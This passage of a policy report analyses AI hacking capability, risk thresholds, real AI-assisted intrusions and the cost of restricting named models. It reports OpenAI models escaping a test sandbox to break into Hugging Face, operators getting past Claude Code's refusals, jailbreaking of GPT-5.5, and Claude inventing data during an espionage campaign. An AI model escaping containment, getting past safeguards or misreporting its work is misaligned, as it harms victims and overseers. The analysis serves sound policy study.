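The researchers then multiply the added harm by a factor for how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for ordinary access through a public service, less than 1 for restricted access, and can be more than 1 for open weights, because users can copy the model and remove its safeguards. An ability that is acceptable in a model kept inside a company can therefore be unacceptable in one that is released for download. In its August framework, the White House did roughly the reverse, asking to review closed models and exempting open ones.

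They estimate that making a model at the level of Mythos Preview available to the public would add about $67.9 billion a year in harm from cybercrime. They describe the inputs as illustrative, and the result deserves little weight as a forecast. The result scales with an estimate that cybercrime costs about $500 billion a year, which has a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. About 73% of the added harm comes from common crimes such as phishing and email fraud, which aren't what made Mythos unusual. Their calculation also leaves out any help AI gives defenders. If better defences cancelled all the added harm from those common crimes, about $18.25 billion a year would remain.

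Anterola and colleagues compare these totals with $1 billion, the damage figure in California's definition of a catastrophic risk. Under their central assumptions, a developer would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of the public level to keep the total below that figure. They conclude that the total is clearly above $1 billion for public access and clearly below it for internal use, and that the result for vetted access depends on how well the vetting works.

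The comparison makes public release look worse than the evidence supports. California's figure is for a single incident, while theirs is a yearly total of many small crimes, as they acknowledge. $1 billion is only 0.2% of the $500 billion baseline, so almost any technology that made criminals slightly more productive would exceed that threshold. The finding that public access exceeds it was therefore close to inevitable.

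### A threshold based on one cyber range

Their proposed minimum threshold doesn't depend on the dollar figures. A developer would have to add safeguards once its model could complete AISI's range "The Last Ones" at a rate distinguishable from zero, using up to 100 million tokens and a fixed harness. No model had finished the range before 2026, so the first completions show a real change in ability. Further thresholds would cover finding flaws autonomously and breaking into hardened targets from start to finish.

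This is the most concrete capability level in any of these proposals. It names no model, and an outside tester can check it. In April, it would have applied to both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. In July, it would have applied to Kimi K3, the first open-weight model to finish the range. An evaluator looking only for "state-of-the-art" models would have missed Kimi K3.

The statistical rule has two problems, however. Anterola and colleagues require the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero so that one lucky run can't decide the result. But with the method they chose, a single success is always enough to meet this requirement. One success in ten attempts, for example, gives a lower bound of about 0.25%. A dangerous model can also go undetected by chance, since a model with a true success rate of 5% has about a 60% chance of failing all ten attempts. Requiring a lower bound above,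 say, 2% would fix the first problem, and more attempts would reduce the second.

Even when a rule is written as a capability level, the evidence is reported under a model's name. Anterola and colleagues list Mythos Preview with an average of 22 steps and 6 completions out of 10. The 22 steps come from AISI's test of the earlier checkpoint, which finished the range 3 times, and the 6 completions come from the newer one. This doesn't affect their conclusion, since both checkpoints finished at least once. But under a stricter threshold, such as five completions in ten, one checkpoint would have passed and the other failed, though both have the same public name.

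Vulnerability discovery is harder to attribute to any model. TitanCA, which coordinates several AI agents and has 203 confirmed zero-days in open-source software, has been cited as evidence that AI can already find vulnerabilities at scale. That result belongs to a whole system, much like AISLE's, and a threshold written for models doesn't specify which developer would have to respond to it.

The researchers don't propose a number for biology. A model can supply information, but some stages of an attack require materials and practical laboratory skill. If one unavoidable stage succeeds only 1% of the time, the whole attempt can't succeed more often than that, however much a model helps with the rest. Existing tests mostly measure knowledge, so they reveal little about the stages that may matter most. The companies' lower biological thresholds have similar wording, but those measurements are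 still missing.

Nobody can yet enforce a shared threshold for hacking capability. California penalises developers for breaking their own published frameworks, not for missing an industry-wide standard. The researchers think the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, or a successor to California's law, could eventually set such a standard. Until then, two developers with equally capable models can set different thresholds and each comply fully with its own.

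## Which models have been used in real attacks

Tests measure what a model could do for an attacker. Records of real intrusions can show which models attackers chose. But investigators often can't identify the model, and developers who can identify it may publish only a product name. In the main cases of 2025 and 2026, the only model known to be a flagship was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which broke into another company during one of OpenAI's own tests.

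### The espionage campaign of September 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to break into companies and government agencies. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

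Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets, approved the move from scouting to attack, and decided what to steal. The percentage depends on what counts as work. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes, so Claude's share of the time was about 96%. But the person's few minutes included the decision to attack. Claude also overstated its findings and sometimes invented data, so some of its work was worthless and the operators had to check everything it claimed.

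Anthropic named the product, Claude Code, but not the model version. Claude Code can run on several Claude models, so outsiders can't tell whether the attackers used the flagship. Anthropic thought the case probably reflected how attackers use other leading models too, but acknowledged that it can see only how Claude is used.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for download, found an intruder in its systems in July 2026. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an attack that an autonomous AI agent system carried out from start to finish. The company had more than 17,000 recorded events to study but couldn't identify the model behind them. It suggested that the model was either a jailbroken hosted one or an unrestricted open-weight one.

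Both guesses were wrong. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible. OpenAI had been running them on the hacking benchmark ExploitGym with reduced safeguards when they escaped the test environment and went looking for the answers. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which Fortune (2026) called OpenAI's most powerful publicly available model and which, according to The Decoder, had also beaten Claude Mythos 5 on AISI's range "The Last Ones". The other was a more capable research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

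After a longer investigation, OpenAI concluded that the prototype had driven most of the intrusion. Between 11 and 13 July, the models ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face. They also gained administrator-level control of a connected cluster of machines and downloaded four private code repositories. No person had told them to attack Hugging Face. The incident is therefore strong evidence that leading models can break into a real company's network, but it is not evidence of which models attackers prefer.

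The defenders at Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack data. The defenders then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on the company's own machines. At the time, GLM-5.2 had the best hacking results of any open-weight model in AISI's tests.

### The government breach in Taiwan

On 12 August 2026, the Israeli security company Dream published research on a four-day breach of an Asian government. *Autonomous AI agents hit Asian government in four-day breach* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the attackers compromised 85 government accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. They also reached a nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies. Dream didn't name the country. According to *China-Linked Hackers Use AI Agents in Autonomous Attack on Taiwan* (Paganini, 2026),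 the Financial Times identified it as Taiwan and the attackers as suspected Chinese hackers. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs then confirmed the attack without blaming a particular state.

Dream recovered the attackers' working files. SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* describes a system that ran up to eight agents at once and was built on two open-source agent platforms, Hermes and OpenClaw. These platforms are harnesses, and the newsletter Exploring ChatGPT points out that nobody knows which model they were running.

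Some press reports missed this distinction. TechRadar wrote that the attack used "eight open-source AI models", apparently mistaking agents for models. Eight agents can all be copies of one model, and an open-source harness can send requests to either a closed-weight or an open-weight model. The public evidence doesn't show which kind the attack used, or whether it was a flagship model.

The agents seem to have carried out most of the attack. *The Agentic AI threat cluster*, from Tenable, another security company, calls it "near-autonomous" rather than fully autonomous because people selected the targets, set the objectives and assembled the system. Tenable also notes that only Dream has published a technical analysis, and that no second company has corroborated a link to the Chinese state.

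### Lone operators and criminals

The clearest case involving a model from an open-weight developer is smaller. In July 2026, Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, reported on a Chinese-speaking operator who ran DeepSeek inside Hermes. UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* describes the operator sending a single instruction and leaving the agent to pick targets. DeepSeek did the searching, but Unit 42 attributes the confirmed damage to manual work. According to Tenable, the operator personally stole data from three systems and ran commands on 11 others.

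The operator chose DeepSeek for its minimal safety controls, according to Ampcus Cyber's *Chinese-Speaking Actor Uses DeepSeek and Hermes Agent for Autonomous Cyberattacks*. OpenAI said its safeguards had refused the same person's requests, and it disabled a linked account. DeepSeek also offers its models through a hosted service, so we can't tell from the name alone whether the operator had downloaded one.

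*Thailand's Ministry of Finance Targeted With Hermes AI Agent Running Unattended* (2026), by the security company Hunt.io, describes an attack that used the same harness. Between 9 and 13 July, Hunt.io found files from the attack, which Hermes had largely carried out. The operator had got into several of the ministry's systems.

AI acts less autonomously in ordinary crime. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, considers the breach of nine Mexican government agencies in 2025 and 2026 more representative than Anthropic's espionage case. One skilled operator used Claude Code and ChatGPT to work faster but directed every stage. Claude Code refused at first, but within 40 minutes the operator had got past the refusal and begun the live attack.

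CSIS also describes AI tools made for criminals. Xanthorox provides malicious code with instructions for as little as $300. Two kinds of ransomware, FunkLocker and RALord, share encryption mistakes that came from templates generated by another such tool, WormGPT. The Russian group Fancy Bear built AI into malware called LAMEHUG, but the security company CrowdStrike found that this did not make the malware meaningfully more effective or sophisticated.

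In these cases, AI mostly made familiar methods faster and cheaper, and a criminal doesn't need a flagship model to write a convincing phishing email. But this is only indirect evidence that criminals use older or smaller models. WormGPT and Xanthorox are brand names, and a seller can replace the underlying model without changing the name. CSIS also called autonomous attacks "largely aspirational", but the intrusions of July 2026 have made that judgement out of date.

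### The PHP flaws of October 2026

On 21 October 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had reported the flaws after audits using OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches...* (2026). By 26 October, attacks had succeeded against a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026).

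The flaws are good evidence that leading models help researchers find serious problems, but they don't belong in a list of attacks by AI models. A decoy records an attack but not the tools used to write it, and once the flaws were public, a skilled person could have written the attack without AI.

The PHP flaws and a run of other disclosures that month led the AI researcher Nathan Lambert to re-examine an earlier argument. He had written that GLM-5.3, whose weights had been public for over a month, had reached the level of Mythos Preview, and that there was little public evidence of harm. He concluded that an open-weight Mythos in April would have sped up existing trends without causing a disaster. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by this conclusion but is "nervous about it".

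Lambert's argument has the advantage of not requiring anyone to identify the model, since widespread damage would be visible whatever caused it. But a month is short, because attackers need time to adopt a new tool and victims may take weeks to notice an intrusion. GLM-5.3 did have the ability, since Epoch AI had used it to build a working attack on the Firefox browser. As Lambert points out, an attacker would still have needed several further steps to do harm with that attack.

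### Who can see which model an attacker used

The record of AI attacks depends heavily on who keeps the logs.

| Incident | Model identified | How it became known |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | Claude, version not given | Anthropic saw the use of its own service |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | OpenAI's prototype and GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI traced the attack to its own tests |
| Taiwan, July 2026 | None | Dream recovered the attackers' files |
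| Lone operator, July 2026 | DeepSeek | The agent exposed its own files |

The developer of a closed-weight model can log every request and search the logs for misuse. According to the malware catalogue Malpedia, Anthropic's misuse report of September 2026 covers 37 labelled threat groups. In another analysis, Anthropic sorted 13,873 observations of malicious activity, all involving generally available models rather than Mythos Preview.

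Nobody has a comparable log for a model that people run on their own machines. A company that hosts an open-weight model can monitor its customers, but the developer can't monitor copies running elsewhere. The evidence in the Taiwan, Thailand and DeepSeek cases came from the attackers' own files, which at least two of the three operators had left exposed by mistake. A more careful operator with a downloaded model would probably be missing from the record or appear in it as an attacker using an unknown model.

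A little arithmetic shows how far this could distort the picture. Suppose investigators identify the model in a fraction c of attacks that use closed-weight models, and in a fraction o of those that use open-weight ones. Then

recorded ratio of closed to open = true ratio × (c / o)

If the record showed three closed-weight attacks for every open-weight one, but investigators were five times as likely to identify a closed-weight model, there would really be three closed-weight attacks for every five open-weight ones. Nobody has measured how often investigators identify either kind of model, so we can infer very little from the recorded ratio about which kind most attackers use.

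Records of misuse of closed-weight models are also incomplete, because developers miss some cases and choose which others to publish. Even with full access to the logs, a developer may not act on them. On 27 June, a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym test and advised that the run didn't need to stop. OpenAI noticed the activity connected with the Hugging Face intrusion only on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had published its account.

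The espionage campaign still shows that a state-backed group could hand most of an intrusion to a model much less capable than Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced more than six months later. None of the cases here involved Mythos, but that is weak evidence about its danger, because few people could use it and attackers may also have managed well enough without it.

### Booz Allen's Cyber Weapon Index

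In the Taiwan case, investigators could identify the harness but not the model. Booz Allen, a US government contractor that sells cyber services, has evidence that the harness can matter as much as the model. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) introduced the Cyber Weapon Index, which ranked nine American and nine Chinese models on how well they could attack a network alone. On the same day, Booz Allen launched a product for stopping autonomous attacks (Booz Allen, 2026), so it had a commercial reason to make those attacks look alarming.

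The index averages two scores. The first measures whether a model can find flaws in compiled software without seeing the source code. One test uses a small program with a planted flaw, and a harder one uses a large library with a real flaw. The second score measures how far the model gets through a seven-stage attack on a company network, with and without a stolen login. Each model controlled an attacking machine directly, with no added tools. Booz Allen based the scores on the network's logs rather than the model's reports of its actions.

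| Rank, 2 September | Model | Finding flaws | Network attack | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Mythos | 74 | 86 | 80 |
| 2 | Grok-4.5 | 43 | 55 | 49 |
| 3 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 39 | 53 | 46 |
| 4 | Muse Spark 1.1 | 20 | 56 | 38 |
| 5 | Kimi K3 | 38 | 38 | 38 |
| 6 | GLM-5.2 | 27 | 47 | 37 |
| 7 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 22 | 50 | 36 |
| 15 | Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 | 27 | 13 |

Only Mythos reliably took full control of the network. Grok-4.5, Muse Spark 1.1 and the open-weight GLM-5.2 also took full control, but apparently only in some runs.

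Booz Allen then gave Claude Sonnet an attack harness and reported that it "rivaled" Mythos. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* takes the model to be Sonnet 5 and says the supporting software closed a 67-point gap. The evidence doesn't establish that the gap closed, because Booz Allen published no score for Sonnet with the harness and compared it to Mythos without one. A harness might have improved Mythos too, so only a test of both models in the same harness could show whether the gap had closed.

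The harness may also have made Sonnet less likely to refuse, which would explain part of the change. Booz Allen found that a model that refuses an attack in one setup may carry it out in another. The result is still good evidence that ranking models without harnesses can badly understate what a lower-ranked model can do. Booz Allen expects that some open-weight models could also complete the whole attack with a good harness, but it hadn't tested any with one.

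The report is inconsistent about the genuine flaw. It states that all nine leading models tested on the flaw scored zero, but two sentences later it states that Anthropic's leading models found it and that Mythos 5 understood it well enough to exploit it. The Next Web suggests that the zero refers to the scoring and not to every attempt.

The first ranking was out of date within a week, and Booz Allen revised it in an updated edition that added newly released models. According to *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* (Sanabria, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra joined Mythos in completing the attack reliably. Sanabria, a security writer, complained that Booz Allen gave no costs, which matter a great deal to criminals, and assumed that nobody was actively defending the network.

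By 28 October, Booz Allen's *Cyber Weapon Index* (2026) covered 30 models. Claude Opus 5 ranked first, GPT-6.1 Sol fourth and Ember-1, a new American model, fifth. Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 refused to attack without special authorisation, so their results partly reflect their safeguards. The highest score for attacking a network among Chinese models had risen from 47 to 70, compared with 86 for the best American model. The score of 70 went to GLM-5.3-Flash, which ranked seventh overall. People can run that model on their own computers, without a provider monitoring its use.

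## Why findings attach to model names

Booz Allen's index covered 30 models by October, but the best-known restrictions of 2026 all concerned closed-weight flagships from Anthropic and OpenAI. Six explanations could account for this, and several can be true at once, but none fits every case.

### The flagship may really be ahead

In April, Mythos Preview led other models in writing exploits, as Anthropic's Firefox test and Epoch AI's index showed. AISI, which doesn't sell AI models, also found it a step up from earlier leading models, in a field that was already improving fast. It was therefore accurate in April to name Mythos as unusually good at writing exploits.

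Earlier models already had some of these capabilities, though. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the think tank IAPS, treats Mythos as an urgent national security risk but also notes that models had sophisticated hacking abilities throughout 2025, and that Opus 4.6 was a notable jump in February 2026. Firefox's security fixes give a rough idea of how much each model contributed. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Wiblin puts them at about 25 a month in 2025 and about 65 a month in February and March, when Opus 4.6 and a good harness were helping. In April there were 423, and Wiblin credits roughly 230 to 270 of those to the search with Mythos. So the older model and its harness had more than doubled the rate before Anthropic announced Mythos, and Mythos then seems to have added far more.

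A finding that accurately names one model becomes outdated when other models catch up. Two students replicated GPT-2 within six months of its announcement. By September, the open-weight GLM-5.3 was close to Mythos Preview on Anthropic's exploit-writing tasks, and in December AISI found Kimi K3.1 Pro comparable to Mythos 5 on its cyber ranges. Findings about open-weight models also become outdated. In July, AISI called GLM-5.2 the most capable open-weight model at hacking "at time of testing", but Kimi K3 soon did better.

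The June export order only partly fits this explanation. Eight other models reproduced the exploit in Amazon's report, so attaching that exploit to the name "Fable 5" was misleading from the first day. Singling out Fable 5 was more accurate as a judgment of its underlying model, Mythos 5. Anthropic itself said that Mythos 5 was better at hacking than any other model, although Epoch AI judged it only a modest improvement on Mythos Preview.

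### Evaluators can't test everything

Hugging Face hosts more than 200,000 text-generation models, according to CFG. Many are variations on one another, but no institute could test more than a small fraction of them properly. The computing for any one model is affordable. Ten runs of "The Last Ones" with GLM-5.2 cost about $460 at advertised prices. But Irregular's *Science Policy Forum Paper* also lists development effort and disruption to a developer's infrastructure or launch among the burdens of an evaluation.

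When evaluators have limited time and want to know whether any model has reached a certain level, it makes sense to test the one they expect to be strongest. If it fails, weaker models would probably fail too, so one test mostly answers the question. But a pass doesn't show how many other models would also pass. AISI was in this position in April, after Mythos finished "The Last Ones". It didn't publish an analysis of how far open-weight models trailed at hacking until July.

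Institutions build this preference into their methods. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* concentrates on frontier models and adds open ones "where relevant". Mougan, Lahav and colleagues (2026) point out in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* that EU law places its evaluation duties on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on safety, but it bases its risk-assessment grades on their "current flagship models". Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+, while Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral, which all release open-weight models, got an F.

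Nobody seems to have counted how many released models have a published dangerous-capability test. The closest surveys suggest that such tests are patchy for open-weight models:

- Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. One family met all four of their proposed criteria, and most met none. The criteria are meant for risks particular to open weights, so a family that met none may still have had ordinary tests.
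- *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) looked at the documentation of ten of the most-downloaded families released in 2025. Only GPT-OSS came with tests of what the model could do after somebody had tampered with it. The other nine included Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 and GLM-4.5. Their developers may have run such tests without reporting them.
- Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, searched the descriptions of the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face. In 256 of them, they found at least one term to do with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. A term isn't a test, and many safety sections contained only general warnings.

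Chae and colleagues also found that popularity explained less than 1% of the variation in how much safety and governance language a description contained, and that the developer's habits mattered more. Their data can't establish whether testing follows the same pattern. If it does, a widely used model from a developer that tests little could go unexamined for a long time.

Harnesses get even less attention than models. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* describes a survey that identified 13 AI agents with the highest levels of autonomy at the end of 2025. For four of them, developers had disclosed a safety evaluation of the agent itself rather than only the model inside it.

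Some developers do test models that nobody expects to be the most capable. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) covers Meta's tests of a coding model for chemical and biological risks. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a more thorough process for a Swiss open model. Before release, its developers gave candidate versions to a security company for hacking tests, to a defence research centre for an overall risk assessment, and to a government laboratory for tests on chemical, biological and nuclear risks. They also tested versions whose refusals they had removed.

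Limited testing explains a good deal about Mythos, and about why researchers experimented on small models only after Anthropic had published flaws to test those models on. It doesn't explain the export order, because the government left out GPT-5.5 even though AISI had tested it in April and published the results.

### A release forces a decision

Before each release, a developer must decide whether to release one named product. For example, OpenAI chose to withhold GPT-2 and to sell GPT-5.5 with safeguards, and Anthropic chose to restrict Mythos Preview. Developers schedule their testing around the release date. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), OpenAI ran its final safety tests of GPT-5 on the same version it released. The Apertus developers write a report on each candidate version so that someone can decide whether to publish it.

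Evaluators also put most of their effort into the model awaiting a decision, which can distort comparisons. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI compared its maliciously fine-tuned GPT-OSS with DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 as their developers had released them. This was a cautious choice for OpenAI's purposes, because it made GPT-OSS look worse relative to models that were already public. But the scores are not a fair ranking of the four models, since OpenAI had tried to make only one of them more dangerous.

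The White House's August framework, which covered only models close to release, also fits.

The timing of releases helps explain when developers test and restrict a model, but AISI reported results by name even when no release decision was left to make. It tested the open-weight models DeepSeek V4-Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3.1 Pro when people could already download them.

The link between findings and decisions about named models also helps explain some omissions. A model's ability can rise long after its release without prompting a new decision about the model. Booz Allen gave Claude Sonnet an attack harness and reported that it rivalled Mythos, but there was no launch to postpone or newly named model to restrict. The same is true when a larger token budget lets an old model finish a longer attack.

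### An order needs a recipient

Anthropic could obey the June order by switching off two products. Moonshot AI couldn't have done the same for Kimi K2.7, because people already had copies.

In July, Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued that banning American companies from using Chinese open models would do little to stop hostile governments or criminals, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). He wanted tighter controls on what goes into powerful models, such as advanced chips. Such controls would give governments someone to address, because a chip has a seller and an exporter even when no one controls the finished model. Amodei runs a company that sells closed-weight models, but that doesn't weaken the point about having someone to address.

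This explanation accounts well for the absence of open-weight models from the June order. It also fits the breach in Taiwan, where investigators identified the attackers' harness but not the model, so nobody knew which developer to approach.

It can't explain why the government chose Fable 5 over other closed-weight models. OpenAI could have switched off GPT-5.5 just as easily. Claude Opus 4.8, which by Anthropic's account could produce the same exploit, is an even better comparison, because Lutnick could have added it to the letter he was already sending. The government must have had another reason, such as a belief that the model under Fable 5 was much stronger, or its dispute with Anthropic.

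A restriction needs to be addressed to a particular company only if it has to take effect immediately. Under the compute laws, for example, developers work out for themselves whether they are covered.

### There is no agreed scale of ability

An evaluator would need a shared scale to report a finding about hacking ability without naming a model. Such a scale is hard to build because a model can be good at one hacking task and poor at another.

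*The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*, an article in The Decoder, describes tests by Vidoc Security that show how uneven two strong models can be. Vidoc gave GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 an open-source coding agent and asked them to find flaws that Anthropic had showcased. Opus 4.6 reproduced the OpenBSD flaw in all three runs, while GPT-5.4 missed it every time. Both models found a flaw in how the Botan encryption library checks certificates in every run. In wolfSSL, another encryption library, both looked at the right code but misunderstood the rule it was meant to follow.

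The OpenBSD result also conflicts with Semgrep's test, in which Opus 4.6 and four other models rarely explained the whole flaw. The harness and the scoring may account for much of the difference. With results like these, two laboratories wouldn't yet agree on which models have reached the level "can find subtle memory flaws".

In practice, the model's name came to stand for a level of capability. The security professionals who wrote to Lutnick discussed "Mythos-class" models, and the unnamed official who defended the order referred to a bar that Mythos had set. These references gave readers a rough idea of what was meant, which a success rate on an unfamiliar benchmark would not have done.

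However, a model's name is a poor substitute for a capability scale because it suggests ability at every kind of task. Mythos ranked first in Booz Allen's original index but 15th of 17 in Semgrep's test for one kind of web flaw, though Semgrep had to run it inside a different product.

Some usable capability levels exist. OpenAI has its "High" threshold, Epoch AI has a common index for about fifteen benchmarks, and Anterola and colleagues proposed a threshold based on finishing "The Last Ones". Uneven ability makes it hard to build a single scale for all hacking, but people could still agree on a few important tasks. Developers, governments and evaluators don't yet all use the same level.

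### A named model makes a better story

A developer that announces an exceptionally dangerous model is also announcing an exceptionally capable one. Critics made this point about Mythos from the start. In a commentary for the think tank CEPA, James Lewis attributes part of the alarm to a deliberate publicity campaign to support regulatory capture, in which a company shapes rules in its own favour, but he gives no evidence of a campaign. The Financial Times, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that Anthropic was holding Mythos back until it had enough computing power to serve customers. If so, the restriction had a commercial reason as well as a safety one.

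In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quotes a friend's view that outsiders can't distinguish real concern from marketing without government oversight. AISI's tests that same month helped distinguish the two by confirming a step up in ability, but they didn't establish why Anthropic had restricted access.

In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, Newport complained that many people had taken Anthropic at its word, and he was right that they repeated its claims with little checking. The Future of Life Institute's index states as fact that Mythos had identified thousands of zero-days, a figure Anthropic had extrapolated from 198 reviewed reports. Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, said in an explainer video that Mythos could break into "almost any computer on Earth", a line he later withdrew.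 But Newport went too far in suggesting that Mythos might be little more than Opus 4.6 tuned for a handful of benchmarks. The later results on exploits and cyber ranges make that very unlikely.

Rivals can use a model's name too, as AISLE did when it titled a post about its own product *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*. OpenAI had a reason to publicise any comparable string of discoveries by GPT-5.5, and Wiblin takes its silence as a hint that GPT-5.5 was less impressive. This is weak evidence because, as he acknowledges, OpenAI may not have tried much.

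A company doesn't always benefit from tying a capability to its own model. In April, Anthropic emphasised how far ahead Mythos was. In June, when its products were switched off, it emphasised that eight other models could do what Amazon had shown. Both claims can be true, since they concern different tasks, but each suited Anthropic at the time. Moonshot had an interest in playing down its model's abilities from the start, and told the public that it had reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skills.

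### What the headlines show

No one appears to have published a count or content analysis of Mythos coverage. *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026), the closest study, compares 12,924 English-language news articles about AI from North America, China, India and the Middle East, and reports a cautionary bias in the North American ones. The study compares regions rather than models, so it can't show whether Mythos got more attention than its results deserved.

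Individual headlines are at least suggestive. The Decoder's article on AISLE and Vidoc is mostly about what other models could do, but its headline begins with Mythos. Axios reported in a spring headline that OpenAI wasn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers, naming Anthropic's model but not OpenAI's. The Decoder did name GPT-5.5 when it reported AISI's results, though as a match for Mythos.

Headlines and titles about open-weight models sometimes left out the models' names. AISI's July analysis was about GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, but neither appears in the headline of Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) or The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox fixes into working one-click exploits for six releases before users received the updates.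 The report's title on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page begins "AI can turn security fixes into working exploits", though it would very likely have named the model if it had been Mythos.

A simpler explanation for some of this is that journalists may largely be repeating the evaluators' choice of words. AISI's title in July referred to "leading open weight models", and the two news outlets followed its wording. When AISI put Kimi K3.1 Pro in a title in December, a news headline named it too, next to Claude Mythos 5.

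Alarm about AI doesn't need a named model either. Bode (2026), in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, attacks weeks of coverage in September that, by his account, warned of software in general killing everyone. He blames the technology industry for persuading the press, so in his view companies can also benefit from an unnamed danger. A handful of headlines and opinion pieces can't establish how the press behaves overall, but they do show that Mythos became the usual point of comparison, even in reports about other models.

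### A quantity, a product and a level

The compute laws, the June order and the White House framework were all responses to powerful models, but officials need different information to apply each.

| | Compute thresholds | June export order | White House framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the text specifies | 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | State-of-the-art ability, judged with classified tests |
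| What officials need | The developer's training records | A company that controls the model | Test results for each model |
| When it first applies | At the threshold, often before release | Three days after release | Shortly before release |
| Open-weight models | Covered if above the threshold | Not covered | Not covered as of August |

A rule based on a numerical threshold avoids most of the pressures to name specific models. Officials don't have to guess which model leads, and the rule covers little-known developers on the same terms as famous ones. Officials name specific models only in marginal cases, such as when the European Commission designates a model below its threshold.

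A capability level ought to avoid them too, but the White House's testing conditions still singled out the same few companies. AISI ran Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 on the same ranges, which shows that this isn't inevitable.

The June order relied on a model name from the start, so the Commerce Department didn't have to define a capability level or show which other models had reached it. This let the department act within hours of its first call to Anthropic.

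## Whether restrictions on named models misallocate oversight

A government or company misallocates oversight if the same effort, spent elsewhere, would prevent more harm. Effort here includes evaluators' time, officials' attention, and losses to defenders and ordinary users who can't use a model. By this definition, a restriction on a named model can do some good and still be a misallocation. It can also be the best use of effort even though it leaves similar models unrestricted.

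### A simple model

A restriction prevents harm only until attackers can get the same ability somewhere else, but its costs continue for as long as it lasts. For a restriction that stays in place at least until an unrestricted equivalent exists,

net benefit = h × L − c × T

where h is the harm avoided per month, L is the number of months until the equivalent exists, c is the monthly cost to defenders and users, and T is the number of months the restriction lasts.

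Suppose a restriction prevents $50 million of harm a month, costs $20 million a month and lasts seven months. These figures are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones.

| Months until an unrestricted equivalent exists | Harm avoided | Cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $140 million | −$140 million |
| 4 | $200 million | $140 million | $60 million |
| 7 | $350 million | $140 million | $210 million |

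The restriction breaks even if an equivalent model appears after 2.8 months. If one appears after four months, officials could double the net benefit to $120 million by lifting the restriction at that point.

A restriction can have a positive net benefit and still misallocate oversight. If spending the same effort on faster software repairs would have brought a net benefit of $100 million, the restriction would be the worse choice with a four-month lag but the better one with a seven-month lag.

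The lag L depends on the ability. AISI's July tests put open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places GLM-5.3 at the long end of that range on Epoch AI's combined index. For the exploit in Amazon's report on Fable 5, L was zero, because eight other models could already write it.

Much of the argument over the June export order was about which of these lags applied. The order kept the underlying model's stronger abilities from attackers for 18 days if Amazon's bypass exposed them, but it kept nothing from anyone if the bypass exposed only what other models could do. With the invented figures, the order was worth its cost only if the chance that the bypass exposed those stronger abilities was above 40% (20/50). The public evidence suggests a lower chance, but an official who expected attacks to cost far more than $50 million a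 month could reasonably have acted on a small chance.

It is also unclear what counts as an unrestricted equivalent. GPT-5.5 came out two weeks after the Mythos announcement and scored similarly on several tests, but AISI's testers needed six hours to get past its safeguards. An attacker with that much skill may have had to wait a few weeks for a model equivalent to Mythos, while someone who couldn't write a jailbreak would have had to wait for an open-weight model.

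### Time to patch

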